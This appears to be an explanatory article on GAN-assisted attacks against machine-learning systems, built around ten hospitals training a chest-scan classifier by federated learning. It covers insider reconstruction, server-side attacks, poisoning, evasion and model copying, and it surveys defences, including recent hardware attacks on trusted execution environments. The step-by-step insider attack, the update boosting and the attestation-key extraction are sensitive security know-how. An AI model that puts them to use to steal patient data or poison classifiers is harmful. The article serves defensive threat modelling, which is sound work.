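# Attack-specific defences against GAN-based attacks, and how they differ from general protections

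## GANs and the attacks built on them

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into samples such as images, and the discriminator scores how likely each sample is to be real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design as a way of modelling data, and people have since used it to make images, text and audio. A GAN-based attack targets a machine-learning system and uses a generator, usually trained as part of a GAN, for an essential step. The generator may rebuild private training images, make corrupt examples that spoil a model's training, alter an input so that a model processes it incorrectly, or produce the queries an attacker uses to copy a model. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) surveys these attacks and their countermeasures.

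### Classifiers, scores and gradients

Most of the systems under attack are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a chest scan, and returns a confidence score for each class it covers, for example 0.93 for pneumonia, 0.05 for a tumour and 0.02 for a healthy lung. The scores add up to one. The classifier computes them through a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called parameters or weights, often number in the millions.

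Training sets those constants. The developer runs labelled examples through the network and measures the error with a loss function, which is large when the correct class gets a low score. The developer then computes the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Moving every parameter a small step in the opposite direction to its gradient entry lowers the loss, and many thousands of such steps produce a working classifier.

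The same calculation works on the input. With the parameters fixed and the pixels treated as adjustable, the gradient shows which change to each pixel would raise the score for "tumour". Anyone who has the parameters (white-box access) can compute this gradient exactly. Someone who can only send inputs and read the scores (black-box access) has to estimate it, for instance by changing an input slightly and recording how the scores change.

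### The GAN objective

Goodfellow and colleagues put the contest between the two networks into one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real sample, $z$ is a list of random numbers (the "noise"), and $G(z)$ is the sample that the generator makes from it. $D$ is the discriminator's score, its estimate of the probability that a sample is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The objective is the average logarithm of the discriminator's score on real samples plus the average logarithm of one minus its score on generated samples. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise this total and the generator to minimise it.

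If the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, the total is about −0.21. If it cannot tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, the total falls to about −1.39, which is a success for the generator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the game as zero-sum, meaning that one network's loss is the other's gain. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving because the other does.

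In practice, the developer alternates between one or more gradient steps on the discriminator and one on the generator, whose gradient passes backwards through the discriminator. The generator appears only in the second half of the formula, which contains no real samples, so it never receives a real image. It learns about the real data only through the discriminator's scores and gradients, which makes the method useful to someone who wants data they cannot see.

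If both networks had unlimited capacity and the discriminator reached its optimum at every step, training would converge until generated samples had the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator output 1/2 for every sample. This convergence is not guaranteed for actual networks. In one failure, which Goodfellow and colleagues nicknamed "the Helvetica scenario", the generator maps too many different noise inputs to the same sample.

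### Federated learning and the ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals want to train a classifier for chest scans, but none has enough scans alone and none may send its patients' images to the others. They use federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send model updates to a server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), all at Google, introduced the method under that name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Older papers also call it collaborative learning.

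Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current shared model, the global model, to the participants. (With millions of phones it would pick a random fraction of them; with ten hospitals it can use all ten.) Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans for a few passes and sends the changed parameters back. The server then averages the ten versions, weighting each by the amount of data behind it:

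$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

In this formula, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the parameters from hospital $k$, $n_k$ for its number of scans, and $n$ for the total number of scans. A hospital with 3,000 of the group's 20,000 scans contributes 15 per cent of the average. The average becomes the new global model, which the server sends out for the next round. When the model stops improving, the hospitals charge outside clinics to send in a scan and get back the model's confidence scores.

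No scan leaves its hospital in any of this, but McMahan and colleagues noted that the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. For some simple text models, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Later descriptions are sometimes less careful. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) write in the background section of *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that updates do not reflect personal information, although their survey lists leakage from gradients among the threats. Privacy also depends on the global model, which every participant receives in full, repeatedly, while it is still learning.

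### What a generator gives an attacker

Any network that scores samples can serve as the discriminator in a GAN, including a classifier trained on other people's private data. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) compares this arrangement to a police sketch artist drawing a suspect they have never seen from a witness's feedback. The generator produces new samples that resemble a class but need not match any single record, so whether this harms anyone depends on the class. Hitaj and colleagues point out that an attacker who targets a model trained on ordinary medical records gets generic-looking records and perhaps learns nothing, whereas a model trained on cancer patients' records would lead the attacker to generate fictitious patients who all have cancer.

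A generator also narrows the attacker's search. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost every setting of them looks like static. An attacker who adjusts the pixels directly, following the gradient towards a high score for "Alice", tends to end up with static that the classifier confidently labels as Alice but no human would recognise as a face. With a generator trained on public photographs of other people, the attacker searches over the noise input $z$ instead, and any $z$ they try produces an image that looks more or less like a face.

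Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) measured the difference a GAN makes in *The Secret Revealer*. They trained face classifiers on 1,000 people and a GAN on images of other people, then tried to recover the faces of the 1,000. They measured attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the right person. Against the strongest of their face models, pixel-by-pixel search scored 0 per cent. The GAN on its own, producing realistic faces without using the classifier, also scored 0. Combining the two raised accuracy to 46 per cent. The private information therefore comes from the classifier, and the generator makes it recoverable. On a classifier of chest X-rays with seven private classes, the attack scored 71 per cent with the generator and 14 per cent without, which is roughly what guessing would give.

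### Five families of attack

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) maintain *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it includes evasion, poisoning, data reconstruction and model extraction, and it sorts attacks partly by the stage of a model's life when they occur. None of these categories requires a GAN, but a generator makes certain attacks in each of them easier, or possible with less data. The hospitals' model could be exposed to five families of GAN-assisted attacks, from its first round of training through its use by paying customers.

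*Reconstruction during federated learning* is an insider attack that happens while the training rounds are still running. One of the participants trains a private generator, using each new global model as the discriminator, as Hitaj and colleagues first did in 2017. In the example, a dishonest employee at one hospital might target a rare disease that only one other hospital has treated. The generated scans would become sharper as the global model got better at recognising the disease.

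*Model inversion* takes place after training and rebuilds recognisable examples of a class from the finished model. Zhang and colleagues used this attack in their face and X-ray experiments. Their attacker needs the model's parameters and a set of public images, which need not include anyone in the private set. Any of the ten hospitals could mount this attack years later from its saved copy of the classifier, and so could anyone who stole a copy.

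*Poisoning* is the corruption of training data or updates so that the trained model misbehaves. Crude poison is easy to spot, and a generator can make it harder to detect. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) describes an attack that begins with reconstruction. The attacker uses a GAN to imitate the other participants' data, then trains on the imitations so that the global model fails on one chosen class but still performs well on the rest. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) describes VagueGAN, a generator that makes data that look legitimate but carry damaging noise. In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) use GAN-made poison against federated models for industrial inspection. At the hospitals, a single poisoner among the ten could train the shared model to classify a certain tumour as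 healthy while barely changing its overall accuracy.

*Evasion* alters the input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator to output a small change for any image it receives, with a discriminator to keep the altered image realistic. The main gain was speed. Once trained, the generator altered 1,000 images in under a hundredth of a second with no further access to the target, while a method that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. The attack also worked without the discriminator, succeeding 91.1 per cent of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 98.3 per cent with it. Evasion can target classifiers of other kinds of data too, and Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work by Hu and Tan, who used a GAN to disguise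 malware. For the hospitals, the danger begins when they open the paid service, since a customer could submit a doctored scan to support a false insurance claim.

*Model copying*, or model extraction, means training a model to imitate another from its answers to queries. The usual obstacle is finding suitable queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested different sets of queries on a classifier that labelled small photographs of objects with 95.5 per cent accuracy. Queries from a closely related photograph collection produced a copy with 93.5 per cent accuracy, but pictures of house numbers produced one with only 66.6 per cent. To avoid relying on borrowed images, they trained a generator to produce images on which the copy and the original disagree, while training the copy to agree with the original. The two classifiers together fill the discriminator's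 role. After 20 million queries, the copy had 0.92 times the original's accuracy. For a classifier of house-number digits, the figure was 0.99 after 2 million queries, though this slightly overstates the generator's contribution, because purely random images already gave a copy with over 84 per cent accuracy on that task. The method uses the full list of confidence scores, which the hospitals would be selling. A customer could use it to copy the model without owning any scans, then stop paying and perhaps open a rival service.

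### Neighbouring subjects

In all five families, the GAN is the attacker's tool and some other model is the target. Attacks on GANs themselves, such as attempts to find out what a hospital's image generator learned from its patients, are a separate field, surveyed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2022). Detecting fake photographs, voices and videos is also separate, because those fakes usually deceive a person rather than a model. A generator can also serve the defender. Cai, Xiong and colleagues (2021) describe such designs in an earlier survey also called *Generative Adversarial Networks*, and Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) review many of these defences in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*.

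### Two kinds of defence

Defenders can use general protections or attack-specific defences. General protections guard data or computation without targeting a particular attack. They include secure hardware, which keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine; cryptography, which can let a server add up ten hospitals' updates without reading any one of them; and differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record or participant can change what the system releases. An attack-specific defence, which some of the literature calls a "pointed" countermeasure, breaks a step that one kind of attack depends on. For example, the defence published alongside VagueGAN checks participants' models for a consistency that GAN-made data leave behind. Encrypting every update would not stop the hospitals from averaging in one that a poisoner had trained on generated tumours. The consistency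 check is designed to counter that poisoner, but it would not stop an eavesdropper on the network.

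## Describing the attack before choosing a defence

An attack-specific defence breaks one step of one attack, so a defender has to know the attack's steps before choosing a defence. A page of notes is enough to record who the attacker is, what they can see, what they can change, what they want, and what has to go right for them to get it. Security researchers call most of this a threat model. The last entry matters most here, because the attack fails if any one of the things it needs goes wrong. Writing it out can also save effort on attacks that would have failed anyway. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examined methods of rebuilding training data from federated updates. Some of these attacks relied on strong assumptions about the set-up, and relaxing those assumptions could weaken the attacks substantially.

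An attacker's role largely determines what they can see and change. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by role in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*. A participant can observe the global model, control its own training and replace its own update. The server can alter the global model and, unless secure aggregation hides them, inspect each participant's update. An outsider can intercept traffic or query the finished model once the service is running. A concern such as "someone might reconstruct our scans" therefore covers several problems, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

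### The insider attack step by step

In the attack that Hitaj and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker is a participant who has no control over the server and appears to follow the rules. All participants have agreed on the network's structure and its list of labels, so the attacker knows that a class exists and which output belongs to it, despite having no examples of it. The attacker wants images that look like members of that class.

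In the simplest case, two participants have images of handwritten digits. The victim has 3s and 1s. The attacker has only 1s, but has also declared a label of their own, $c$.

1. Both participants train honestly until the shared model and their local models pass a chosen level of accuracy.
2. The attacker downloads the current model and keeps a copy to use as a discriminator.
3. The attacker trains a private generator until the copy gives its images a high score for "3".
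4. The attacker generates a batch of these images, labels them $c$, and adds them to their own training data.
5. The attacker trains on the mixture and uploads the result as an ordinary update.
6. The victim downloads the altered model, trains on real 3s and 1s as usual, and uploads in turn.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat. The false label in step 4 looks like vandalism, but it is what turns the shared model into a proper discriminator. Write $f_a(x)$ for the score that the model gives image $x$ for the victim's class $a$, here the 3s. The generator's loss is

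$$L_G = -\log f_a(G(z)),$$

which is small when the model takes generated images for 3s. The victim and the attacker, meanwhile, both train the shared model, and the terms that matter are

$$L_{\text{shared}} = \underbrace{-\log f_a(x)}_{\text{victim, real 3s}} \;\underbrace{-\,\log f_c(G(z))}_{\text{attacker, generated 3s}}.$$

The scores for all classes add up to one, so raising the generated images' score for $c$ lowers their score for $a$. The shared model learns to give real 3s a high score for $a$ and generated ones a low score, as a GAN's discriminator does. The victim does the half of this training that needs real data.

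The false label also changes how the victim trains. Suppose the model used to give the victim's real 3s a score of 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. The attacker's generated 3s are now fairly good, so training the model to label them $c$ also shifts some real 3s towards $c$. If the score of those real 3s drops to 0.60, their loss rises to about 0.51, ten times as much. The victim's next round of training can only correct this by strengthening the features that distinguish a real 3 from the attacker's imitation. The attacker's generator was missing these details, and the attacker gets them with the next download of the model.

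### What the experiments found

Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and on the AT&T collection, which has ten greyscale photographs of each of 40 people. In the digit tests, the victim had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9, and the network had an eleventh output for the attacker's false label. They varied how much of the model the participants exchanged, from all of it down to 10 per cent in each direction, and concluded that sharing less does not protect the victim as long as the model still becomes accurate.

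The first experiment on faces split the photographs of 40 people between two participants. The attacker got what the paper calls considerably good reconstructions. Some were noisy because the collection is small and the model was less accurate when participants uploaded little. A second experiment had 41 participants. Forty were honest, and each had photographs of one person. The attacker had no photographs and trained only on the generator's output, but the generator still produced the targeted person's face.

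Another digit test isolated the effect of the false label. The victim and attacker had no classes in common and trained until the shared model was more than 97 per cent accurate. The attack worked to some extent without the false label, but the images were much clearer with it, even after only 50 passes per participant. The generator began to give good results once the model's accuracy reached 80 per cent.

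These results are pictures, and the researchers judged them by eye, printing generated digits beside the closest training images. They reported no attack accuracy of the kind that Zhang and colleagues later measured. The experiments show that the attack can produce a recognisable face, but not how often it would.

### What has to go right

The procedure and the tests together give a list of conditions, and each is a place where a defence could act.

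- **Time.** The attacker has to take part while the model is still learning, over many rounds. Someone who arrives after training has to use model inversion instead.
- **A usable copy of the model.** The attacker computes gradients through the global model, so they need its parameters, including those behind the target class's output.
- **A target.** They have to know which output to aim at. They need not know what it stands for: Hitaj and colleagues point out that a class labelled "jj3h221f" would still turn out to contain horses.
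- **Accuracy.** The global model has to recognise the class well. When the researchers added so much noise that the model stopped learning, the generator produced nothing clear.
- **Influence.** The falsely labelled images need a label to go under, and the resulting update has to change the global model noticeably.
- **Likeness.** Members of the class have to resemble one another closely enough for a typical example to give something away.

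Part of the influence condition is easier to meet than it first seemed. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) objected in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* that an ordinary participant has no power to add an output to everyone's network. But the attacker can use an existing label instead. In the version that Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023) describe in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, $c$ is a class the attacker already holds, and the attacker mixes the fakes with real examples of that class.

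### Does averaging wash the attack out?

The other part of the influence condition is harder to settle. In the original experiments, the participants trained in turn, so the victim could receive a model the attacker had just altered. A federated server averages the attacker's version with everyone else's before the victim receives the result. Hitaj and colleagues expected their attack to work equally well with averaging but did not test it.

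Wang and colleagues ran the attack on the AT&T faces with 20 participants, and it failed to converge. They attribute this to averaging, which made the attacker's influence trivial. The attack also sharply reduced the shared model's accuracy and made it fluctuate from round to round, which somebody running the training might well notice.

Huang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2023, when their attack produced recognisable images under standard federated averaging and three variants of it. They also counted how many rounds the attack took as they varied the number of participants and the share the server selected each round.

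| Share selected each round | 10 participants | 50 participants | 100 participants | 200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 rounds | 77 rounds | 393 rounds | failed |
| Half | 50 rounds | 89 rounds | 120 rounds | failed |
| 30 per cent | 95 rounds | 72 rounds | 110 rounds | 198 rounds |
| 10 per cent | 149 rounds | 211 rounds | 188 rounds | 320 rounds |

Averaging many participants in each round dilutes the attacker's update, which is why the attack failed when the server averaged 100 or 200 of the 200 participants. If the server selects only a few, the update is diluted less, but the attacker has to wait through most rounds. Of the settings in the table, the attack succeeded fastest with ten participants who all trained in every round, as the hospitals do.

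Huang and colleagues did not try 20 participants, so the two papers do not directly contradict each other, but success with both 10 and 50 suggests that the failure at 20 came from the set-up rather than a general limit. Their face results should also be discounted somewhat, because although the reconstructions kept features such as glasses, the researchers chose by eye the generated image most like the victim's. Even so, a small group would be unwise to rely on averaging for protection.

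An attacker can also counteract the dilution by enlarging its update. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes how, in a poisoning attack, a participant whose update counts for a fraction $\alpha$ of the average multiplies its change by $1/\alpha$ before sending it. A hospital with 15 per cent of the scans would multiply its change by about 6.7, so the change would keep its full strength after averaging. However, the update would be unusually large, which the server may notice if it can see updates one by one.

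Some later surveys describe the weakness differently. According to Hasan (2023), in *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning*, the malicious participant's influence may become insignificant after several iterations. Wang and colleagues were writing about the number of participants, not time, and the difference matters to anyone hoping that a long training run will protect them. The table is hard to reconcile with an influence that fades over time, since with 100 participants, all selected, the attack succeeded after 393 rounds.

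### When the server is the attacker

Wang and colleagues designed an attack for a dishonest server, which, unlike the participants, sees each participant's update before averaging. Hitaj and colleagues' attacker learns what a class looks like, but the server can use these individual updates to try to learn what a class looks like in one chosen participant's data.

The server trains a GAN whose discriminator distinguishes real images from generated ones, identifies their class, and distinguishes the victim's images from other participants'. In each round, the discriminator starts from the global model plus the victim's latest update, which biases it towards the victim's data. The server can use the test set it keeps for checking the model's progress as a source of real images.

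The third job needs examples from each participant, which the server does not have, so it makes substitutes. It starts with random noise and adjusts it until training on it would have produced the update that the participant sent:

$$X_k = \arg\min_{X}\; \lVert u_k - u(X) \rVert_2 + \lambda\, TV(X)$$

Here $u_k$ is the real update from participant $k$, $u(X)$ is the update that the made-up images $X$ would cause, and $TV$ is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the images from becoming speckled. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

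In the passive version, the server does nothing else, and federated training proceeds normally. In the active version, it sends the victim a separate copy of the model and never mixes in the other participants' updates, so the copy learns only from the victim.

The tests gave the victim's data a feature that no other participant's data had. In a ten-participant test on handwritten digits, the victim's digits were rotated, and the passive attack reproduced rotated digits. In a ten-participant test on faces, the victim had photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photographs of the same two people without glasses. The attack recovered both people with glasses. A generator that had learned only the class would not be expected to favour images with glasses.

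Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks in their 20-participant test using the inception score, an automatic rating of generated images. The passive attack scored 1.42, the active attack 1.61, and Hitaj and colleagues' attack 1.18, while real photographs scored 1.55. The active attack scored higher than real photographs, so the score does not measure likeness to the victim, and the glasses are better evidence.

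Unlike the insider's attack, the server's attack needs no false labels, boosting or class that belongs to only one participant, but it does need to read individual updates. Secure aggregation would therefore remove its main source of information, whereas Hitaj and colleagues expected secure aggregation to be useless against their insider attack. Server-side reconstruction has since grown well beyond GANs. *No More Guessing* (2026) divides the methods into those that optimise an image directly, those that use a generative model and those that work out the input analytically.

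### Typical examples and real records

Critics have objected most strongly to the likeness condition. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, argue that an attack violates privacy only if the attacker learns more about the training examples than about other members of the same class. By that standard, a generated 9 does not violate privacy, because it looks like the 9s in the training set only in the way that it looks like any 9. A useful classifier has to contain this sort of information, and Melis and colleagues see its recovery as a sign that machine learning works.

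They illustrate the point with a classifier that sorts faces by gender. A GAN aimed at the class "female" produced generic female faces, from which nobody could tell whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the training set. In face recognition, the generated face resembles a particular person only because each class contains one person, whose photographs all look similar. They add that the active attack assumes one participant holds all the data for the target class, and that they knew of no real deployment where this was the case.

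They are right about what the attack recovers. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that the generated face of "Alice" is not a photograph from her phone. The 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues also suggest this. Their attack did badly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, where images in the same class vary much more than images of the same digit do.

A typical example of a class can still be harmful. Besides the cancer patients mentioned earlier, Hitaj and colleagues give several cases in which the class itself is the secret. A generator trained against private voice recordings would produce unintelligible speech, but that speech could still reveal which language the speaker uses, or whether the speaker is a man or a woman. One trained against a collection of pornography would reveal what kind of images the owner keeps. An inexact image of Alice's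 face could still show that she wears glasses. Hitaj and colleagues concede that people may disagree about which of these cases count as violations. A sensible test is whether the attacker learns anything that a textbook or a public photograph would not have told them, and in the pneumonia case they probably don't.

The point about deployments is slightly weaker than it was, but it still stands. *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels* (Yu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google Research, studies the case where the attack does most harm, in which each participant holds one class. Its examples are face and speaker recognition, and *Federated Learning with Only Positive Labels by Exploring Label Correlations* (2024) adds fingerprints and irises. These are research settings, and for reasons separate from this attack, Yu and colleagues treat the parameters for each person's class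 as sensitive, so the server never sends them to anyone else. An insider would therefore lack the output that the generator has to aim at.

The objection also applies to this attack alone, and insiders have others. *Dealing Doubt* (2024), a survey, describes a method by Wei and colleagues in which a malicious participant first spoils the global model's performance on a chosen class. The class then contributes more to the next aggregate update, from which the attacker reconstructs a target image. For text, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, go further without any GAN. Their attacker follows the rules throughout. With $c$ participants, it takes the average gradient $G$, removes its own contribution $G_{\text{adv}}$, and keeps the average of everyone else's:

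$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{adv}}}{c-1}$$

It then guesses candidate sentences, checks each against $R$, subtracts the gradients of those confirmed, and repeats on what remains. The method recovered up to 80.2 per cent of sentences word for word, with no false positives, in settings where earlier methods recovered none exactly. It assumes that the server averages raw gradients, which is simpler than the several passes of local training that the hospitals use. Still, a defender can no longer assume that an insider will recover only typical examples.

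### The description for the ten hospitals

The hospitals need to describe two attackers: a dishonest employee at one hospital and a dishonest server operator. Suppose both want scans of the rare disease that only one hospital has treated.

| | Employee at another hospital | Operator of the server |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees** | The full global model every round, the list of labels, their own hospital's scans | The global model, every hospital's separate update, a test set |
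| **Can change** | Their hospital's training images, labels and update | The model sent to each hospital |
| **Wants** | Scans typical of the disease | Scans typical of the disease as the victim's patients have it |
| **Method** | Trains a generator against each global model and returns the fakes under a false label | Trains a generator against the victim's updates, with or without isolating the victim |
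| **Has to go right** | Takes part in enough rounds; holds the parameters for the disease's output; the model recognises the disease; the false labels survive averaging; the scans resemble one another | Can read single updates; can rebuild useful substitutes from them; has suitable test images; for the active version, nobody compares the models that different hospitals receive |
| **Closest evidence** | Recognisable images after 20 rounds with ten participants; poor results on varied photographs | Victim-specific digits and faces with ten participants |

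The hospitals can check two of the employee's conditions before they spend anything on a defence. One is how well the global model recognises the disease. The 80 per cent mark comes from digits with thousands of examples each, and a few dozen scans from one hospital may carry too little weight for the model to learn the class properly. The attack would then probably fail, but the classifier would also be of little use to a clinic looking for that disease.

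The other is how much the scans resemble one another. Chest scans share a layout, as faces do, which helps the attacker. If the class covers 40 patients, a generated scan will mostly show what the disease looks like, which the employee could have found in a journal. If it covers one patient with several scans, the case is close to Alice's, and the result may show that patient's anatomy. None of the experiments used chest scans in federated training, so the surest way for the hospitals to fill in this entry is to run the attack themselves on scans they have permission to use.

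## Checking what hardware, cryptography and differential privacy already stop

To attack the hospitals, the server operator has to read individual updates, while the employee has to receive the global model round after round. If a general protection prevents one of these, the hospitals can rule out that attacker and focus on defending against the other.

Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi (2024), in *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*, pair each attacker with a protection: secure computation against the server, differential privacy against other participants, and encrypted connections against eavesdroppers. The pairings for the server and eavesdroppers are good first guesses. Whether differential privacy protects against other participants depends on how the hospitals set it up, and Hitaj and colleagues tested a set-up that did not help.

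### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a region of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine. The versions now sold for servers protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines, from accessing it. AMD sells this protection as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Nvidia has extended it to graphics processors, as *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes.

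The hospitals also need to know which program is running behind the encryption. The processor identifies it in an attestation report, a signed statement that includes a fingerprint of the software loaded at start-up. The hospitals could agree on an averaging program, publish its code, and refuse to send updates to any machine whose report does not match. The server operator could then neither read individual updates nor swap in a program that isolates one hospital, so both versions of the server's attack would fail.

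That holds on certain assumptions. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer, says users must still trust AMD, its firmware and the ciphers, and must trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware physically. It also notes that attestation proves which code was loaded, but not that the code is correct. Even correct code would not stop the employee's attack, because the averaging program is supposed to send every hospital the new global model, and the employee can train a generator against that model as before.

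The available performance figures come mostly from running language models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput fell by 17.7 per cent for one model and 21.1 per cent for another, and that responses took roughly 21 to 30 per cent longer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for a company called Confidential.ai, found a loss of 1 to 3 per cent on Nvidia's newer B200 with careful configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with stock software. Averaging ten updates takes much less computation than running a language model, so the hospitals would barely notice the slowdown unless they moved the training itself into the protected machine.

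### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently broken these protections several times, sometimes with very cheap equipment. The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the deterministic memory encryption in server processors. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it.

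In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this with an interposer built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Signing software processes a secret number piece by piece, fetching an entry from a small table for each piece. The researchers recovered the number by matching the ciphertexts on the memory bus to the table's entries. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully trusted status, which let them sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running their workload without protection.

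Battering RAM uses a module that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros to make several memory addresses lead to one physical location. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a $159 device that makes the memory discard a write. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt properly, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to forge attestation reports. They could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50 per cent chance of success per attempt, and read its memory. Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack is carried out in software.

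AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. The practical answer is to control where the machine is kept. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres make it harder to plant an interposer, and Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places.

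Physical security does not stop an attack from the hypervisor. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (November 2026) reported two such attacks on AMD servers. Mior targets the start-up phase, when a security co-processor fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The researchers redirected the co-processor's writes to a graphics card under their control. When the co-processor checked the values it had written, the card could return them, while part of the real table stayed uninitialised. The researchers could then read and change a protected machine's memory, and make a malicious machine report a harmless one's fingerprint. The memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor they tested. *Mior* (2026), the researchers' summary, describes it as a software-only attack, although the attacker must control both the hypervisor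 and the server's BIOS.

An attacker needs only control of the hypervisor to use Skyfall. A processor's cache predicts where data sits from a short hash of the address. *SKYFALL* explains how an attacker can choose an address whose hash collides with that of protected data, then sample what the cache still holds. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way. AMD has issued firmware and microcode fixes for both Skyfall and Mior, dated 12 August. The Hacker News reported that AMD planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors.

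Two other weaknesses do not involve the processor's secrets. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. None of the seven methods tested for tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this.

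The other is leakage through side channels, which are clues such as timing or message size. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found several in Google's platform. In their example, the platform counts which apps people use on which phones, and the attacker's fake users have already reported five combinations. One encrypted message between servers is then 190 bytes long if the next person reports one of these combinations and 217 bytes if they report a new one. The researchers propose adding a random amount of padding. Updates from the hospitals always contain the same number of parameters, so their length would reveal nothing, but leakage through message timing and memory access remains an open problem.

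The risk to the hospitals from these attacks depends on who controls the server. An operator who rents a protected machine from a large cloud company controls neither the racks nor the hypervisor, and would need an accomplice at the company for most of these attacks. If the server is in one hospital's basement, the operator controls the hypervisor and the BIOS and can open the machine, so the hospitals should assume that the operator can read their updates.

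### Adding up updates without reading them

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but no single update. It needs no special processor. Before each round, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One participant adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts the mask from its own.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to sum the numbers 4, 7 and 1, which are their changes to a single parameter. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share 35, and B and C share 8. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −5 becomes 95.

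| Hospital | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +20, +35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | −20, +8 | 95 |
| C | 1 | −35, −8 | 58 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 212, which wraps to 12 |

The server gets the right total because every mask is added once and subtracted once. The 59 alone reveals nothing about the 4, since a random mask makes every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. In a real system, each parameter has its own masks, which the participants' computers generate from shared keys. Each hospital also multiplies its update by its number of scans before masking it, so that the server can compute the weighted average. If B loses its connection halfway through, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining participants supply what is missing.

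Homomorphic encryption achieves the same result by having the hospitals encrypt their updates under a common key. The server combines the ciphertexts so that decrypting the result gives the sum of the updates. The server must not have the decryption key. If every hospital has a copy, one dishonest hospital can hand it to the server and expose everyone's updates, so a careful design splits the key and requires several hospitals to decrypt together.

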